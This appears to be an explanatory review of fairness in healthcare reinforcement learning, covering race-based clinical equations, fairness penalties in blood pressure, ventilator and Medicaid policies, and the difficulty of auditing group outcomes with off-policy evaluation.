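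This is good evidence that the change helped Black patients, although a before-and-after comparison of transplant rates can't rule out every other cause. The 5.3 extra transplants reflect both the new formula and the restored waiting time. Without the second policy, patients already on the list would have kept the disadvantage the old formula gave them. Centres also had to know which patients were Black to correct the error. Not all centres have corrected it consistently, and CU Anschutz reports that 32% of Black patients' listings were changed in the following year.

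Lung medicine has made a similar change. The older equations predicted lower lung capacity for Black people, so a Black patient with damaged lungs could look closer to normal. In 2023, European and American specialist societies endorsed equations that average across groups. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* cites estimates that the new equations allow earlier diagnosis in Black patients, and a retrospective study suggesting that they may also improve access to lung transplants. These findings are weaker than the kidney result because they come mainly from applying the new equations to existing records.

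### When removing race could do harm

In both examples the adjustment made Black patients look healthier than they otherwise would, so removing it gave them more care. Other adjustments do the opposite. An older heart disease calculator estimated a higher risk for Black patients than for other patients with the same risk factors. Without the adjustment, fewer Black patients would reach the level of risk at which doctors offer statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. But KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* warns that the adjustment may lead doctors to prescribe statins disproportionately to Black patients. Whether keeping the adjustment leads to too many prescriptions or removing it leads to too few depends on whether the higher estimates were accurate.

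*Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* supports keeping race in the model. Over three years, 35.9% of the Black patients in the study had a heart attack, stroke or other cardiovascular event, compared with 20.7% of the White patients. Race still helped predict risk after the model accounted for the other factors. The paper estimates that leaving race out would understate a typical Black patient's risk by about 3 percentage points, and by more for those at higher risk.

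That is a real loss for a group that already has more heart disease, but the other factors in the model apparently account for most of the 15-point difference. The estimate also comes from deleting race without retraining the model. If developers retrained it, other factors that differ by race would probably make up some of the loss. Mensah (2026), in *Race-Free Equations and Cardiovascular Risk Assessment*, notes that the effect of removing race on estimates of heart risk is largely untested in diverse populations outside North America, so it is unclear how far these findings apply elsewhere.

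Hiding group membership can also do harm by preventing a policy from correcting faulty measurements. In the earlier example, where group B's recorded severity was 2 points too low, a single cut-off for everyone missed many patients in B. A policy that was given each patient's group and learned from true outcomes would treat A's patients at a recorded severity of 6 or above and B's at 4 or above, and would miss nobody.

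### When does race belong in a model?

Whether hiding race helps depends largely on whether the model predicts patients' health or what hospitals have done for them. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* found that adding race to a model of emergency-department admissions made it less sensitive for Black and Hispanic patients, meaning it missed more of those who were admitted. A model can become less sensitive simply by giving a group lower probabilities, and those probabilities may accurately predict whom the hospital will admit. But if doctors had been admitting too few Black and Hispanic patients, a model that uses race would learn to repeat this. Heart attacks and strokes depend less on doctors' decisions, so a link between race and those outcomes is more likely to reflect real differences in risk, even if the causes are social.

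Were and colleagues recommend including race only if it can make the model fairer and developers understand what it represents in their data. They argue that race is a social category and that developers shouldn't use it as a substitute for genetic information. They suggest checking whether facts such as income, education and language could replace it, and cite a model whose predictions of hospital deaths among Black patients improved when its developers added such facts. According to the heart-risk study, one common substitute, a deprivation score for the patient's postal area, is flawed because a neighbourhood's average can be wrong for someone who lives there. Were and colleagues also note that US administrative databases are more likely to record race incorrectly for patients who aren't White.

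An RL policy chooses treatments as well as estimating risk, and a group can have a higher risk without benefiting more from any particular treatment. If the best treatment is the same for patients who differ only in race or sex, a policy gains nothing from using that information, and hiding it removes one way for estimation errors to create unequal care. This may be true of PowerED. But if a drug helps most people and harms a small group, a policy that can't identify the group will give the drug to everyone.

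To answer these questions, researchers need to know which patients belong to which group, and that information is becoming harder to get in the US. Medicare officials stopped collecting some race and ethnicity data in July 2025. Brown University's *Study Shows a Small Change in Dialysis Mortality Calculations Could Have Big Impacts* (2026) reports that leaving these data out of mortality ratings could make thousands of dialysis centres look better or worse with no change in care. Under a new rule, the US health department will also no longer treat a neutral policy's unequal effects as a test of racial discrimination in the programmes it funds, according to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). That test could catch an algorithm that doesn't use race but still gives one group less care.

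## Can fairness be built into the learned policy, and what does it cost?

An algorithm trained without access to race or sex still maximises an average over all patients. Another option is to change the objective. Some of the remedies described earlier do this for particular problems, by dividing an outreach budget fairly, bargaining over exploration, rewriting records so that decisions are counterfactually fair, or giving small groups more weight in training (EQPO). The most general approach includes the gap between groups in the objective.

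### Limits and penalties

Developers can set a limit δ on the gap:

maximise V(π) subject to |V_A(π) − V_B(π)| ≤ δ.

Or they can subtract a penalty for it:

maximise V(π) − λ · |V_A(π) − V_B(π)|.

The multiplier λ sets how much average benefit the programme will give up to shrink the gap. In the counselling example from the first section, half of all patients can get a live call instead of a recorded one. A live call raises success from 60% to 80% in group A and from 50% to 60% in the equally large group B. If a share x of A's patients get live calls, the average success rate is 0.60 + 0.05x and the gap is 0.30x. With no penalty, the best policy gives every live call to A, for an average of 65% and a gap of 30 points.

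With the penalty, the objective becomes 0.60 + (0.05 − 0.30λ)x. A still gets every live call if λ is below 1/6. Above that, B gets them all, the gap disappears and the average falls to 60%. The switch happens at 1/6 because moving live calls from A to B narrows the gap by six points for each point of average success lost, and at λ = 1/6 the objective gives those two changes equal weight.

The policy jumps from one extreme to the other because both quantities change in proportion to x. Limiting the gap avoids the jump. If the gap may not exceed 10 points, a third of A's patients get live calls and the average is 61.7%. Penalizing the *square* of the gap also produces policies between the extremes.

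| λ, applied to the squared gap | Share of A getting live calls | Gap (points) | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 30.0 | 65.0% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 16.7 | 62.8% |
| 1 | 28% | 8.3 | 61.4% |
| 2 | 14% | 4.2 | 60.7% |

An algorithm will still choose a penalized action whenever the reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty. Zhao therefore advises against using large negative rewards alone to rule out dangerous treatments. For the same reason, a penalty alone is not enough if a hospital considers some gap between patient groups unacceptable whatever the benefit.

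### Blood pressure treatment

Chen and Marrero's *Fair Distributional Reinforcement Learning* penalises differences between groups in the whole range of possible outcomes. Ordinary RL estimates the average total reward, while *distributional* RL estimates the probability of each possible total. Two groups can have the same average but very different risks. For example, if everyone in one group gets eight good years, and in another group 80% get ten and the rest get none, both groups average eight.

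The algorithm chooses a blood pressure treatment once a year for ten years. It can prescribe zero to five drugs, each at a half or full dose. The reward is measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health, so the maximum is 10. The patients are simulated from published risks of heart attack, stroke and death.

Chen and Marrero sorted patients into three groups by risk. The "resilient" group is mostly younger White women with normal blood pressure. The "neutral" group is middle-aged, with a mix of Black women and White men. The "vulnerable" group is older, has high blood pressure, and includes many Black men. Training minimises L₁ + λL₂, where L₁ is the algorithm's error in predicting a patient's outcomes and L₂ is the difference in outcomes between typical resilient and vulnerable patients. The gap in the table is the average difference between pairs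 of groups.

| Policy | Resilient | Neutral | Vulnerable | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 9.74 | 7.93 | 5.11 | 7.59 | 3.09 |
| λ = 0.10 | 9.18 | 8.01 | 5.29 | 7.49 | 2.59 |
| λ = 0.25 | 9.01 | 7.66 | 5.56 | 7.41 | 2.30 |
| λ = 0.50 | 8.40 | 7.54 | 5.84 | 7.26 | 1.71 |
| λ = 0.75 | 8.01 | 7.34 | 6.19 | 7.18 | 1.21 |
| Q-learning (ordinary RL) | 9.24 | 7.50 | 5.32 | 7.35 | 2.61 |
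| Clinical guidelines | 5.41 | 4.51 | 3.83 | 4.58 | 1.05 |

The largest penalty cuts the gap by 61% and the average by only 5%, but the effect varies widely by group. The vulnerable group gains 1.08 QALYs, while the resilient group loses 1.73 and the neutral group 0.59. Chen and Marrero conclude that the method reduces disparities without considerably affecting resilient patients, but that is hard to reconcile with a loss of more than a year and a half of healthy life in ten.

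The results for clinical guidelines also suggest that these figures are poor predictions of real health. It isn't plausible that younger women with normal blood pressure would lose over four of their next ten healthy years by following the guidelines. Side effects can't explain a loss that large. The same researchers' later paper puts the loss from a full dose at 0.002 QALYs a year, so even five full doses for ten years would add up to only 0.1. The comparison between penalties is more useful than the comparison with guidelines, because it at least uses the same algorithm throughout.

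### Ventilators in a shortage

During the COVID-19 pandemic, US states drew up rules for rationing ventilators. Most used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which scores the failure of each of six organ systems from 0 to 4. Patients with low scores have the best chance of surviving, so they get priority.

Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, tested whether the same score corresponds to the same risk of death in Black and White patients. They used records of 111,885 intensive-care stays at 118 US hospitals from before the pandemic. The two groups had similar distributions of scores, but Black patients were less likely to die than White patients with the same score. In the top tier of Pennsylvania's priority system, 2.7% of Black patients died, compared with 3.8% of White patients.

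Part of the reason is creatinine, a waste product that SOFA uses to measure kidney failure. Black patients have higher average levels than White patients whose kidneys work equally well. At the same kidney score, their odds of death were 9% lower. (The blood-clotting component erred in the other direction.)

A difference within the top tier doesn't deprive anyone of a ventilator as long as there are enough for that tier. But after adjustment for hospital, Black patients in the lowest tier were also less likely to die than White patients in it, and patients in that tier would be refused ventilators first. Data from the pandemic are consistent with this. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* covers 498 patients whom hospitals scored during a real surge, using a system designed to save the most lives and years of life. Black patients were nearly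 twice as likely as other patients to be in the lowest priority group. In another health system, *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* found higher SOFA scores among Black COVID-19 patients but no significant difference in deaths.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Healthcare Resources*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) trained an RL policy to replace such scores. They simulated a ventilator shortage by replaying 11,773 admissions in which patients had received ventilators at Northwestern Medicine. Each day, a neural network ranks new patients by how much a ventilator would help, taking into account who else is waiting. The reward is 1 when a patient leaves hospital alive and −1 when a patient dies. The main experiments assume that anyone refused a ventilator dies, and that nobody loses one they already have.

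The fairness penalty compares the ethnic mix of patients who have needed ventilators with the mix of those who have received them, and is zero when the two match. To apply it, the policy keeps a running count for each ethnic group, so a patient's chance of getting a ventilator can depend on how many earlier patients of the same ethnicity went without one.

The table shows results on later admissions, with about half the ventilators unavailable. Survival of 100% means as many patients survive as with no shortage.

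| Protocol | Survival | Black patients ventilated | White patients ventilated | White–Black gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 75.2% | 75.7% | 75.7% | 0.0 |
| Youngest first | 77.2% | 81.7% | 72.9% | −8.8 |
| SOFA | 80.9% | 73.6% | 79.1% | 5.5 |
| RL, no fairness penalty | 84.8% | 72.5% | 84.5% | 12.0 |
| RL with fairness penalty | 85.4% | 80.0% | 82.8% | 2.9 |

This is one of the clearest measured examples of amplification in health care RL. Compared with SOFA, ordinary RL saved more lives but more than doubled the gap in access. Almost all the extra ventilators went to White patients, while Black patients' share hardly changed. The gap grew even though the policy learned from actual survival and so wasn't bound to repeat SOFA's errors.

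The penalty removed most of the gap without reducing survival. Survival was 0.6 points higher with the penalty, probably because of differences in how well each version happened to train. Fairness itself can't explain the increase, because a policy that truly maximised survival could not save more lives by pursuing a second goal.

Li and colleagues measure fairness as demographic parity in access. They report survival only for all patients together, so it is unclear how many more Black patients would live.

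### Safety thresholds for each group

Waymark, a company that provides care management to Medicaid patients, has developed a method that handles fairness before the policy is trained. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management*, call it FG-FARL. It works in three steps:

1. A model estimates the risk of an adverse event, such as an emergency visit, for each patient at each point in time.
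2. Each group gets its own cut-off, and records below it count as safe.
3. The policy learns which of nine types of outreach to recommend, using only the safe records.

HACO, an earlier version of FG-FARL described in *Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management* (2025), uses one cut-off for everyone. FG-FARL sets a cut-off for each group in one of two ways. *Coverage* mode counts the same share of each group's records as safe, here about 88%. *Harm* mode counts as many of each group's records as safe as it can while keeping the rate of adverse events among them below a common cap.

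The two modes conflict when one group is sicker. Suppose the least risky 90% of records have a risk below 5% in group A and below 10% in group B. In coverage mode, a record with an 8% risk would count as safe for a patient in B but not for one in A. Harm mode avoids most of this difference but may exclude more of B's records.

Coverage mode worked as designed, keeping coverage between 87.5% and 88.1% for every racial group. The policy's estimated value was −0.165941, identical to HACO's to six decimal places, while imitating past staff decisions scored −0.165938. Basu and colleagues warn against reading much into these similar values, which they attribute to rare adverse events and deliberately simple models.

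The cut-offs may also have had little effect because the policy recommends nearly the same thing to everyone. Its largest coefficient is 0.004, so a typical difference in age or timing changes the odds of any recommendation by less than half a percent. Outcomes still differed between groups, with estimated values of −0.123 for Black patients, −0.127 for White patients and −0.199 for Hispanic patients. Another fairness method produced the same figures. Equal coverage here refers to equal representation in the training data and does not guarantee equal health.

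### The Medicaid study that reports fewer acute events

A second Waymark study reports much larger benefits. Basu, Muralidharan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations*, used records of 3,175 patients in Virginia and Washington to learn which of nine kinds of support to offer next, including help with food, housing, substance use and chronic conditions. Their algorithm, SARSA, is named after the five things it uses in each update: state, action, reward, next state and next action. It revises its estimate of an action's value by

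Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where η is the size of the step and γ is the weight on the future. Because a′ is the action that staff actually took next, the algorithm learns the value of current practice, and Basu and colleagues regard this as a safety advantage.

The reported rate of emergency visits and hospital stays was 46% with SARSA and 58% under usual care, a fall of 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 21.8). This fall was estimated rather than observed. The researchers trained a second model to predict how patients respond to support, then used it to estimate what would have happened to 318 patients under SARSA's recommendations, which those patients' staff never saw. According to the paper's conflict-of-interest statement, all six authors work for Waymark, which provides these services.

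The estimate depends heavily on actions that rarely appear in the records. SARSA recommended substance-use support in 26% of cases, but staff had chosen it in fewer than 0.1%, so the prediction model had very little evidence of its effect. Basu and colleagues argue that a *doubly robust* estimate of 11.2 points makes hidden confounding an unlikely explanation. But as Zhao notes, doubly robust estimators are limited by the same recorded information, so agreement between the two estimates can't rule out a factor that neither includes.

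The fairness results have similar problems. The study measures equalised odds, and reports that the largest difference between racial and ethnic groups fell from 8.9% to 5.6%, and between men and women from 5.3% to 3.8%. Elsewhere it describes the same figures as differences in acute event rates, which is a different measure. About 1% of patients in the study were Asian, so the test set probably contained about three Asian patients. A different outcome for one of them would change the group's observed rate by about 33 percentage points.

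SARSA's reward also has no fairness term. If the gap narrowed, it did so as a by-product of preventing acute events. The study is better read as tentative evidence that RL need not widen gaps.

### Screening for COVID-19

Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning*, used RL for a task that is usually done without it. Their model predicts from blood tests and vital signs whether an emergency patient has COVID-19. Each patient is a state and each diagnosis is an action. The reward for a correct diagnosis is inversely proportional to the size of the patient's ethnic group in the training data. The penalty for a wrong diagnosis is larger when the patient has COVID-19, because positive cases are rarer.

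The model was trained on Oxford patients and tested at three other English hospital trusts. Fairness meant equalised odds, measured as the standard deviation of true and false positive rates across ethnic groups, so 0 is perfect. The table compares four models set to catch about 90% of cases. The adversarial model trains against a second network, which is trained to predict ethnicity from the model's output.

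| Model | Variation in true positive rate: Portsmouth | Birmingham | Bedfordshire | Specificity: Portsmouth | Birmingham | Bedfordshire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 0.066 | 0.069 | 0.059 | 63% | 67% | 80% |
| Adversarial | 0.050 | 0.072 | <0.001 | 60% | 64% | 78% |
| RL, no fairness weights | 0.048 | 0.155 | 0.055 | 52% | 54% | 67% |
| RL with fairness weights | 0.047 | 0.057 | 0.030 | 51% | 57% | 69% |

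The fair RL model had the smallest variation in two of the three trusts. It is weaker on specificity, the share of uninfected patients it correctly clears. In Portsmouth, it would wrongly flag 488 of every 1,000 uninfected patients, while the ordinary network would wrongly flag 369. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such errors mean more tests, costs and anxiety.

The fairness figures have no margins of error, and some rest on few patients. Judging by its confidence intervals, the Bedfordshire data included only about 140 infected patients across all ethnic groups, so the adversarial model's near-perfect score there could easily be due to chance. The evidence is somewhat stronger for a second task, in which the researchers trained the model on data from several trusts and compared its errors between hospitals. The variation in true positive rates was 0.010 for the adversarial model and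 0.022 for the ordinary network.

Later methods use the same basic idea, including two from 2025: EQPO and a model that Basu, Patel and colleagues compared with FG-FARL. Neither tests Yang and colleagues' reward on new patients.

### Can a policy satisfy every criterion at once?

A test usually can't meet equalised odds and also make a positive result equally reliable in every group. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients in group A are infected, and 100 of 1,000 in group B. A test that detects 90% of infections and wrongly flags 10% of uninfected patients in both groups meets equalised odds. In A it flags 180 infected and 80 uninfected patients, so 69% of its positive results are correct. In B it flags 90 infected and 90 uninfected patients, so only 50% are correct. To match A's 69% without missing more infections, the test would have to wrongly flag only 4.4% of uninfected patients in B instead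 of 10%, which would break equalised odds. The two criteria are compatible only if the groups have the same infection rate or the test never flags an uninfected patient.

EQPO had a conflict of this kind on two of its three models. In *A Multi-objective Framework For Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Cimpean, Jonker and colleagues (2023) accept that perfect fairness isn't achievable in practice and propose treating each notion of fairness as a separate objective, balanced against the others and against the main goal. This is sensible because the criteria conflict when each must be met exactly, and a hospital may tolerate small violations of several. But someone still has to choose the balance, and a single fairness score doesn't show what they chose.

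### Making the better-off group worse

A policy can close a gap by harming the group that is ahead, which philosophers call *levelling down*. In the blood pressure study, the clinical guidelines have the smallest gap of any policy and the worst outcomes for every group.

A group's loss counts as levelling down when no one else needed what the group gave up. Ventilators were scarce, so when the fairness penalty lowered the share of White patients who got one by 1.7 percentage points, those ventilators went to other patients. In the blood pressure study, drugs were not scarce, so treating a younger woman worse didn't free any for an older man.

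The results for each group confirm that the sacrifice was unnecessary. If each group got its best result from any RL policy in the table, the three groups would get 9.74, 8.01 and 6.19 QALYs. The average would be 7.98 and the gap 2.37, both better than with no penalty. Nothing in the model rules this out, because the policy's inputs include each patient's age, sex and blood pressure. The original policy evidently treated vulnerable patients badly for reasons unrelated to the needs of the others.

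In a later paper, *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Marrero (2026) try to raise the lower outcomes without reducing the higher ones. They sort simulated patients aged 50 to 54 into three risk groups and use the patient with the best expected outcome in each group as a reference. Training then pulls the other patients' outcomes towards their group's reference. In the high-risk group, the worst-off patient's outcome rose from 17.06 to 19.37 lifetime QALYs, while the best-off patient's stayed at 19.78.

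This avoids levelling down, but it only compares patients within a risk group. The difference between typical low-risk and high-risk patients fell only from 13.0 to 12.6 QALYs. If Black patients are more often in the high-risk group, most of a racial gap could remain. One step of the method also directly adjusts the algorithm's estimates of outcomes, so some of the improvement may be in the estimates rather than in patients' health.

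A simpler safeguard adds a second limit, V_g(π) ≥ V_g(current practice) for every group, so that no group is left worse off than it is now. In a shortage, though, this protects any advantage a group already has.

### People who belong to two groups

Equal averages for men and women, and for Black and White patients, can hide a large gap between groups defined by both sex and race. Suppose the four groups below are the same size.

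| Treatment success | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| White patients | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Average | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Separate penalties on the race gap and the sex gap would both be zero, even though Black women do 20 points worse than Black men or White women. The applications described here mostly don't rule out this kind of gap, because the two Medicaid studies check one attribute at a time and the ventilator policy balances only ethnicity.

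The amount of data limits how finely patients can be divided into groups. FG-FARL's records include seven attributes for checking fairness, which would give 128 combinations even if each had only two values. FG-FARL already uses the common cut-off for any group with fewer than 200 calibration records, because smaller samples give unstable cut-offs, so the smallest groups get no adjustment.

Chen and Marrero define their risk groups by age, sex, race and blood pressure together, so the groups capture some combinations of these traits. They admit that the results depend on how patients are grouped, and suggest replacing fixed groups with a measure of how similar two patients are. That would protect people on the border between groups, but someone would have to decide which similarities matter.

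### Does fairness make learning too slow?

One well-known result suggests that fairness might be built into a learned policy. According to Reuel and Ma, *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues, 2017) began the formal study of the subject. It defines fairness in terms of actions rather than patient groups. In any state, an algorithm may not choose one action more often than another unless the first action's long-term reward really is higher. The rule applies throughout learning, so the algorithm must choose at random until it has good evidence that one action is better.

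A row of 20 states shows why this is slow. One action moves a step to the right and the other returns to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 except the last, which may give 0.5 or 1. An ordinary algorithm can go right 19 times and observe the last reward. A fair algorithm can't favour going right, because the two actions are equally good if the last reward is 0.5. It has to choose between them with equal probability at each step until it happens to go right 19 times in a row, which takes about a million steps on average. Each extra state doubles that number. Jabbari and colleagues prove that this exponential growth is unavoidable under their definition of fairness.

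If the algorithm only has to avoid favouring actions that are *much* worse, the time it needs grows far more slowly with the number of states, but still exponentially with how far ahead it looks.

The theorem matters most for systems that learn on real patients and must treat every one of them fairly from the first day. It has little bearing on the five health applications, which learn from records or simulations. They are free to try one action more than another during training, and they compare groups instead of actions. Li and colleagues trained each ventilator policy in under half an hour. Jabbari and colleagues' definition would not have prevented the gap in ventilator access, since it allows a policy to favour one group whenever that earns more reward.

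### Comparing the prices

The table gathers the costs that the studies report. It leaves out the SARSA study, which had no fairness term to pay for.

| Application | Fairness measure | Change in fairness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure, λ = 0.75 | Average gap in QALYs | 3.09 → 1.21 | Average QALYs fall by 5% |
| Ventilators | Lowest group's access as a share of the highest's | 87% → 95% | None |
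| FG-FARL, compared with HACO | Range of coverage by race | HACO's range not given; 0.6 points with FG-FARL | None detectable |
| COVID-19 in Birmingham, compared with the same RL method | Variation in true positive rate | 0.155 → 0.057 | None; specificity rises from 54% to 57% |
| COVID-19 in Birmingham, compared with an ordinary network | Variation in true positive rate | 0.069 → 0.057 | Specificity falls from 67% to 57% |

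The last two rows describe the same model and the same patients, but compare the model with different baselines. Compared with RL without fairness weights, the model appears to improve fairness without losing performance. It is also slightly fairer than an ordinary neural network, but its specificity is ten points lower. Most of that drop comes from using RL for a task that simpler methods do better.

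The other losses are measured in QALYs, false alarms and scores on a stored dataset, which have no common unit. The fairness gained also differs in kind, since equal access to a ventilator is not the same as equal health, and in amount. In the blood pressure study, reducing the gap by 16% lowers the average by about 1%, and reducing it by 61% lowers the average by about 5%, so a single figure would depend on where the researchers stopped.

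Making a policy fairer without lowering its average performance is good for patients, but it may also mean the baseline was weak. When a fairness term raises the average, as it did slightly for ventilators, the original policy was falling short, and better training might have achieved some of the same improvement without the term.

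## How can a hospital tell whether a learned policy is widening a gap?

Once a policy is in use, a hospital can compare each group's outcomes before and after the switch. Until then, it has to rely on off-policy evaluation, which estimates how the policy would perform using records of patients whom clinicians treated without it. Estimating this separately for each group is much harder.

### Finding patients who were treated the same way

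One approach is to look for patients whose clinicians happened to do what the new policy would have done. *Importance sampling* is the general version of this idea. It gives patient i's record the weight

w_i = the product, over all decisions t, of π_new(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t),

which is how likely the recorded treatments are under the new policy relative to current practice. The estimated value of the new policy is then

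V̂ = (1/N) · Σ w_i R_i,

where R_i is the patient's total reward and N is the number of records. If the new policy always recommends a single action in each state, a record gets a weight of zero as soon as the clinician departs from that recommendation once.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 records with ten decisions each, and 100 of the records come from a minority group. At each decision, clinicians chose the new policy's action 70% of the time. The chance that a record matches the policy on all ten decisions is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, so the hospital can expect about 3 matching records from the minority and 25 from the majority. Each matching record gets a weight of 1/0.7¹⁰, or about 35.

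If the reward is 1 for survival and all three matching minority patients survived, the formula gives an estimated survival rate of 3 × 35.4/100, or 106%. *Weighted* importance sampling avoids such impossible results by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. Its estimates are slightly biased but vary much less. In this example it gives 100%, the survival rate among the matching patients.

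| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 100 | 900 |
| Matching records | 3 | 25 |
| Survivors among them (invented) | 2 | 20 |
| Estimated survival | 67% | 80% |
| 95% confidence interval | 9–99% | 59–93% |

The estimated gap is 13 percentage points, but the minority's figure is compatible with almost any survival rate. There is a 6% chance that no minority record matches. The hospital would need about 3,500 records from the minority, and 35,000 in total, to expect 100 matching minority records.

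A group's evidence shrinks further if clinicians treated its patients differently in the past. If they chose the new policy's action only 60% of the time for minority patients, the hospital could expect 0.6 matching records out of every 100 with ten decisions. Longer stays also shrink the evidence. At 70% agreement, fewer than one in 1,000 records with twenty decisions would match.

### How many patients does an estimate rest on?

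Some policies give several actions a positive probability, so more records count but their weights vary. The *effective sample size* describes how much information remains:

ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

Three patient records with equal weights have an effective sample size of 3. If the weights are 10, 1 and 1, the effective sample size is only 1.4, because one patient's record largely determines the estimate.

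Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, tested a learned sepsis policy on 3,855 intensive-care patients. On average, only 25 of them had a weight above zero, and those patients' stays averaged about 15 hours instead of 52. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common action matched only 167 patients.

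This selection can make a bad policy look good. Under one weighted estimator, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to beat every other policy, because the estimate counted only patients who were well enough to go without treatment. If one group tends to arrive sicker, the few of its patients who count in such an estimate could be its mildest cases.

*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) reports effective sample sizes between 2 and 431 for policies tested on roughly 2,750 intensive-care stays. Dividing the stays into shorter time steps generally lowered the effective sample size, because it gave the policy and the clinicians more chances to disagree. Even at 431, a group that made up a tenth of the total would have an effective sample size of only about 43 if the weights were spread evenly.

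When Sun and Tang compared candidate policies, estimated survival was close to 100% where the effective sample size was small and fell as the effective sample size grew. A developer who picks the policy with the highest estimate will therefore tend to pick one with little evidence behind it. Sun and Tang set a minimum effective sample size before choosing a policy. A hospital concerned about gaps would need to set a minimum for each group.

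Gottesman and colleagues recommend keeping a policy close to what clinicians already do and letting it offer more than one option. Both increase the number of records that can be used to evaluate the policy. But a policy close to current practice will also tend to inherit its gaps, so the policies that are easiest to audit may be the least able to reduce those gaps.

### Filling the gaps with a model

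A *doubly robust* estimate starts with a model's predictions for every patient and corrects them using the weighted records. For a single decision,

V̂ = (1/N) · Σ [Q̂(s_i, π_new) + w_i (R_i − Q̂(s_i, a_i))],

where Q̂(s_i, π_new) is the predicted outcome under the new policy and Q̂(s_i, a_i) is the prediction for the treatment the patient actually got. With enough data, the estimate is correct if either the model or the clinicians' action probabilities are correct, which explains the name.

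The correction for a small group still comes from its few matching records. Suppose the model predicts 80% survival for every minority patient, and two of the three matching patients survived. In the weighted version, the correction is 67 − 80 = −13 points, so the estimate is 67% again. The model helps only as far as it can predict which patients will do better than others, and it may have learned this mostly from the majority.

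Errors in the model can also bias the estimate. In Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis data, the model's estimate of the learned policy's value was about 70, on a scale where 50 already meant that nobody died. A doubly robust estimate using that model suggested that the policy was better than the clinicians. Without the model, the estimates were too noisy to show any advantage.

All of these methods need the probability that a clinician would choose each action. Hospitals don't record this, so researchers have to estimate it. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues, 2018) found in a simple simulation that average errors of 0.06 in these probabilities could change the estimated value by more than 50%. Small errors multiply over a long record, so in the ten-step example, estimating the clinicians' probability as 64% instead of 70% would raise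 a matching record's weight from 35 to 87.

Weighted importance sampling cancels an error that affects every record equally, but not one that is larger for some patients. In Raghu and colleagues' sepsis data, a neural network's estimates of what clinicians would do were about twice as far off for the sickest patients as for the least sick. A model trained on all patients could be similarly inaccurate for a minority group that clinicians treated differently.

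### When the worse policy looks better

Large errors would be less of a problem if they were equally likely to favour any policy. Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, show that they are not. ("Fair" in their title means choosing the better of two policies at least half the time, and has nothing to do with patient groups.)

One of their examples is a row of ten states. Going left earns 1 point and returns to the start, while going right earns nothing until the last state, where each further step right earns 10. The better policy nearly always goes right. The records come from a policy that chose at random for 200 steps, so they rarely include a long stay at the far end. With 1,000 records, ordinary importance sampling rated the short-sighted policy higher about 60% of the time, and the weighted version did so about 95% of the time.

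Importance sampling can also favour policies that do well in short records. In another example, half of the records have 2 steps and half have 80. One policy does well in the short records and has a true value of about 1, while the other does well in the long ones and has a true value of about 40. Yet the weighted estimates were typically 1.98 for the first policy and 0.02 for the second. A hospital could similarly underestimate a policy that mainly helps patients with long stays. If those patients come disproportionately from one group, the error would hide a benefit to that group.

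Methods that avoid importance weights can also give misleading estimates. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, used records of 44,894 Korean stroke patients to learn a policy for choosing drugs to prevent further clots. Importance sampling was useless because the effective sample size was 0.21% of the data. A model-based method estimated that the policy improved outcomes by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). When Rhee replaced each patient's outcome with its difference from the outcome expected given the patient's condition on arrival, the estimate fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291). The smallest clinically important difference on this scale is 0.167.

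Before the adjustment, hospitals that agreed less with the policy also seemed to have more to gain from it, but that pattern disappeared afterward. A comparison of racial groups could go wrong in the same way if one group arrives sicker. Rhee's estimates also varied by age and sex, but the paper warns against reading this as a disparity, because the model was probably extrapolating beyond its data.

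### What an audit should report

A hospital can check what a policy recommends much more easily than what those recommendations would achieve. The hospital in the example can run the new policy on all 10,000 recorded decisions, including 1,000 for minority patients, and count how often it recommends each treatment to each group. The recommendations don't have to match the treatments recorded. This would catch a policy that rarely offers one group a counsellor. However, the check covers only situations that patients reached under current care, and it should compare patients with similar needs.

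Together with those counts, a sound audit would include:

- **Group values.** Each group's estimated outcome under the new policy and under current practice, with confidence intervals and effective sample sizes. Zhao advises using several estimation methods and including simple clinical rules for comparison.
- **The change in the gap.** This needs its own interval. A policy can leave every group's interval overlapping with every other's and still have widened the gap.
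- **Intersecting groups.** If half the minority patients in the example are women, only one or two of their records would match. The audit should then say that it has no usable estimate, since leaving the group out could suggest that all is well.
- **What clinicians do with the advice.** If they follow a recommendation for one group and override it for another, the policy and the care differ. Zhao recommends recording overrides and response times.

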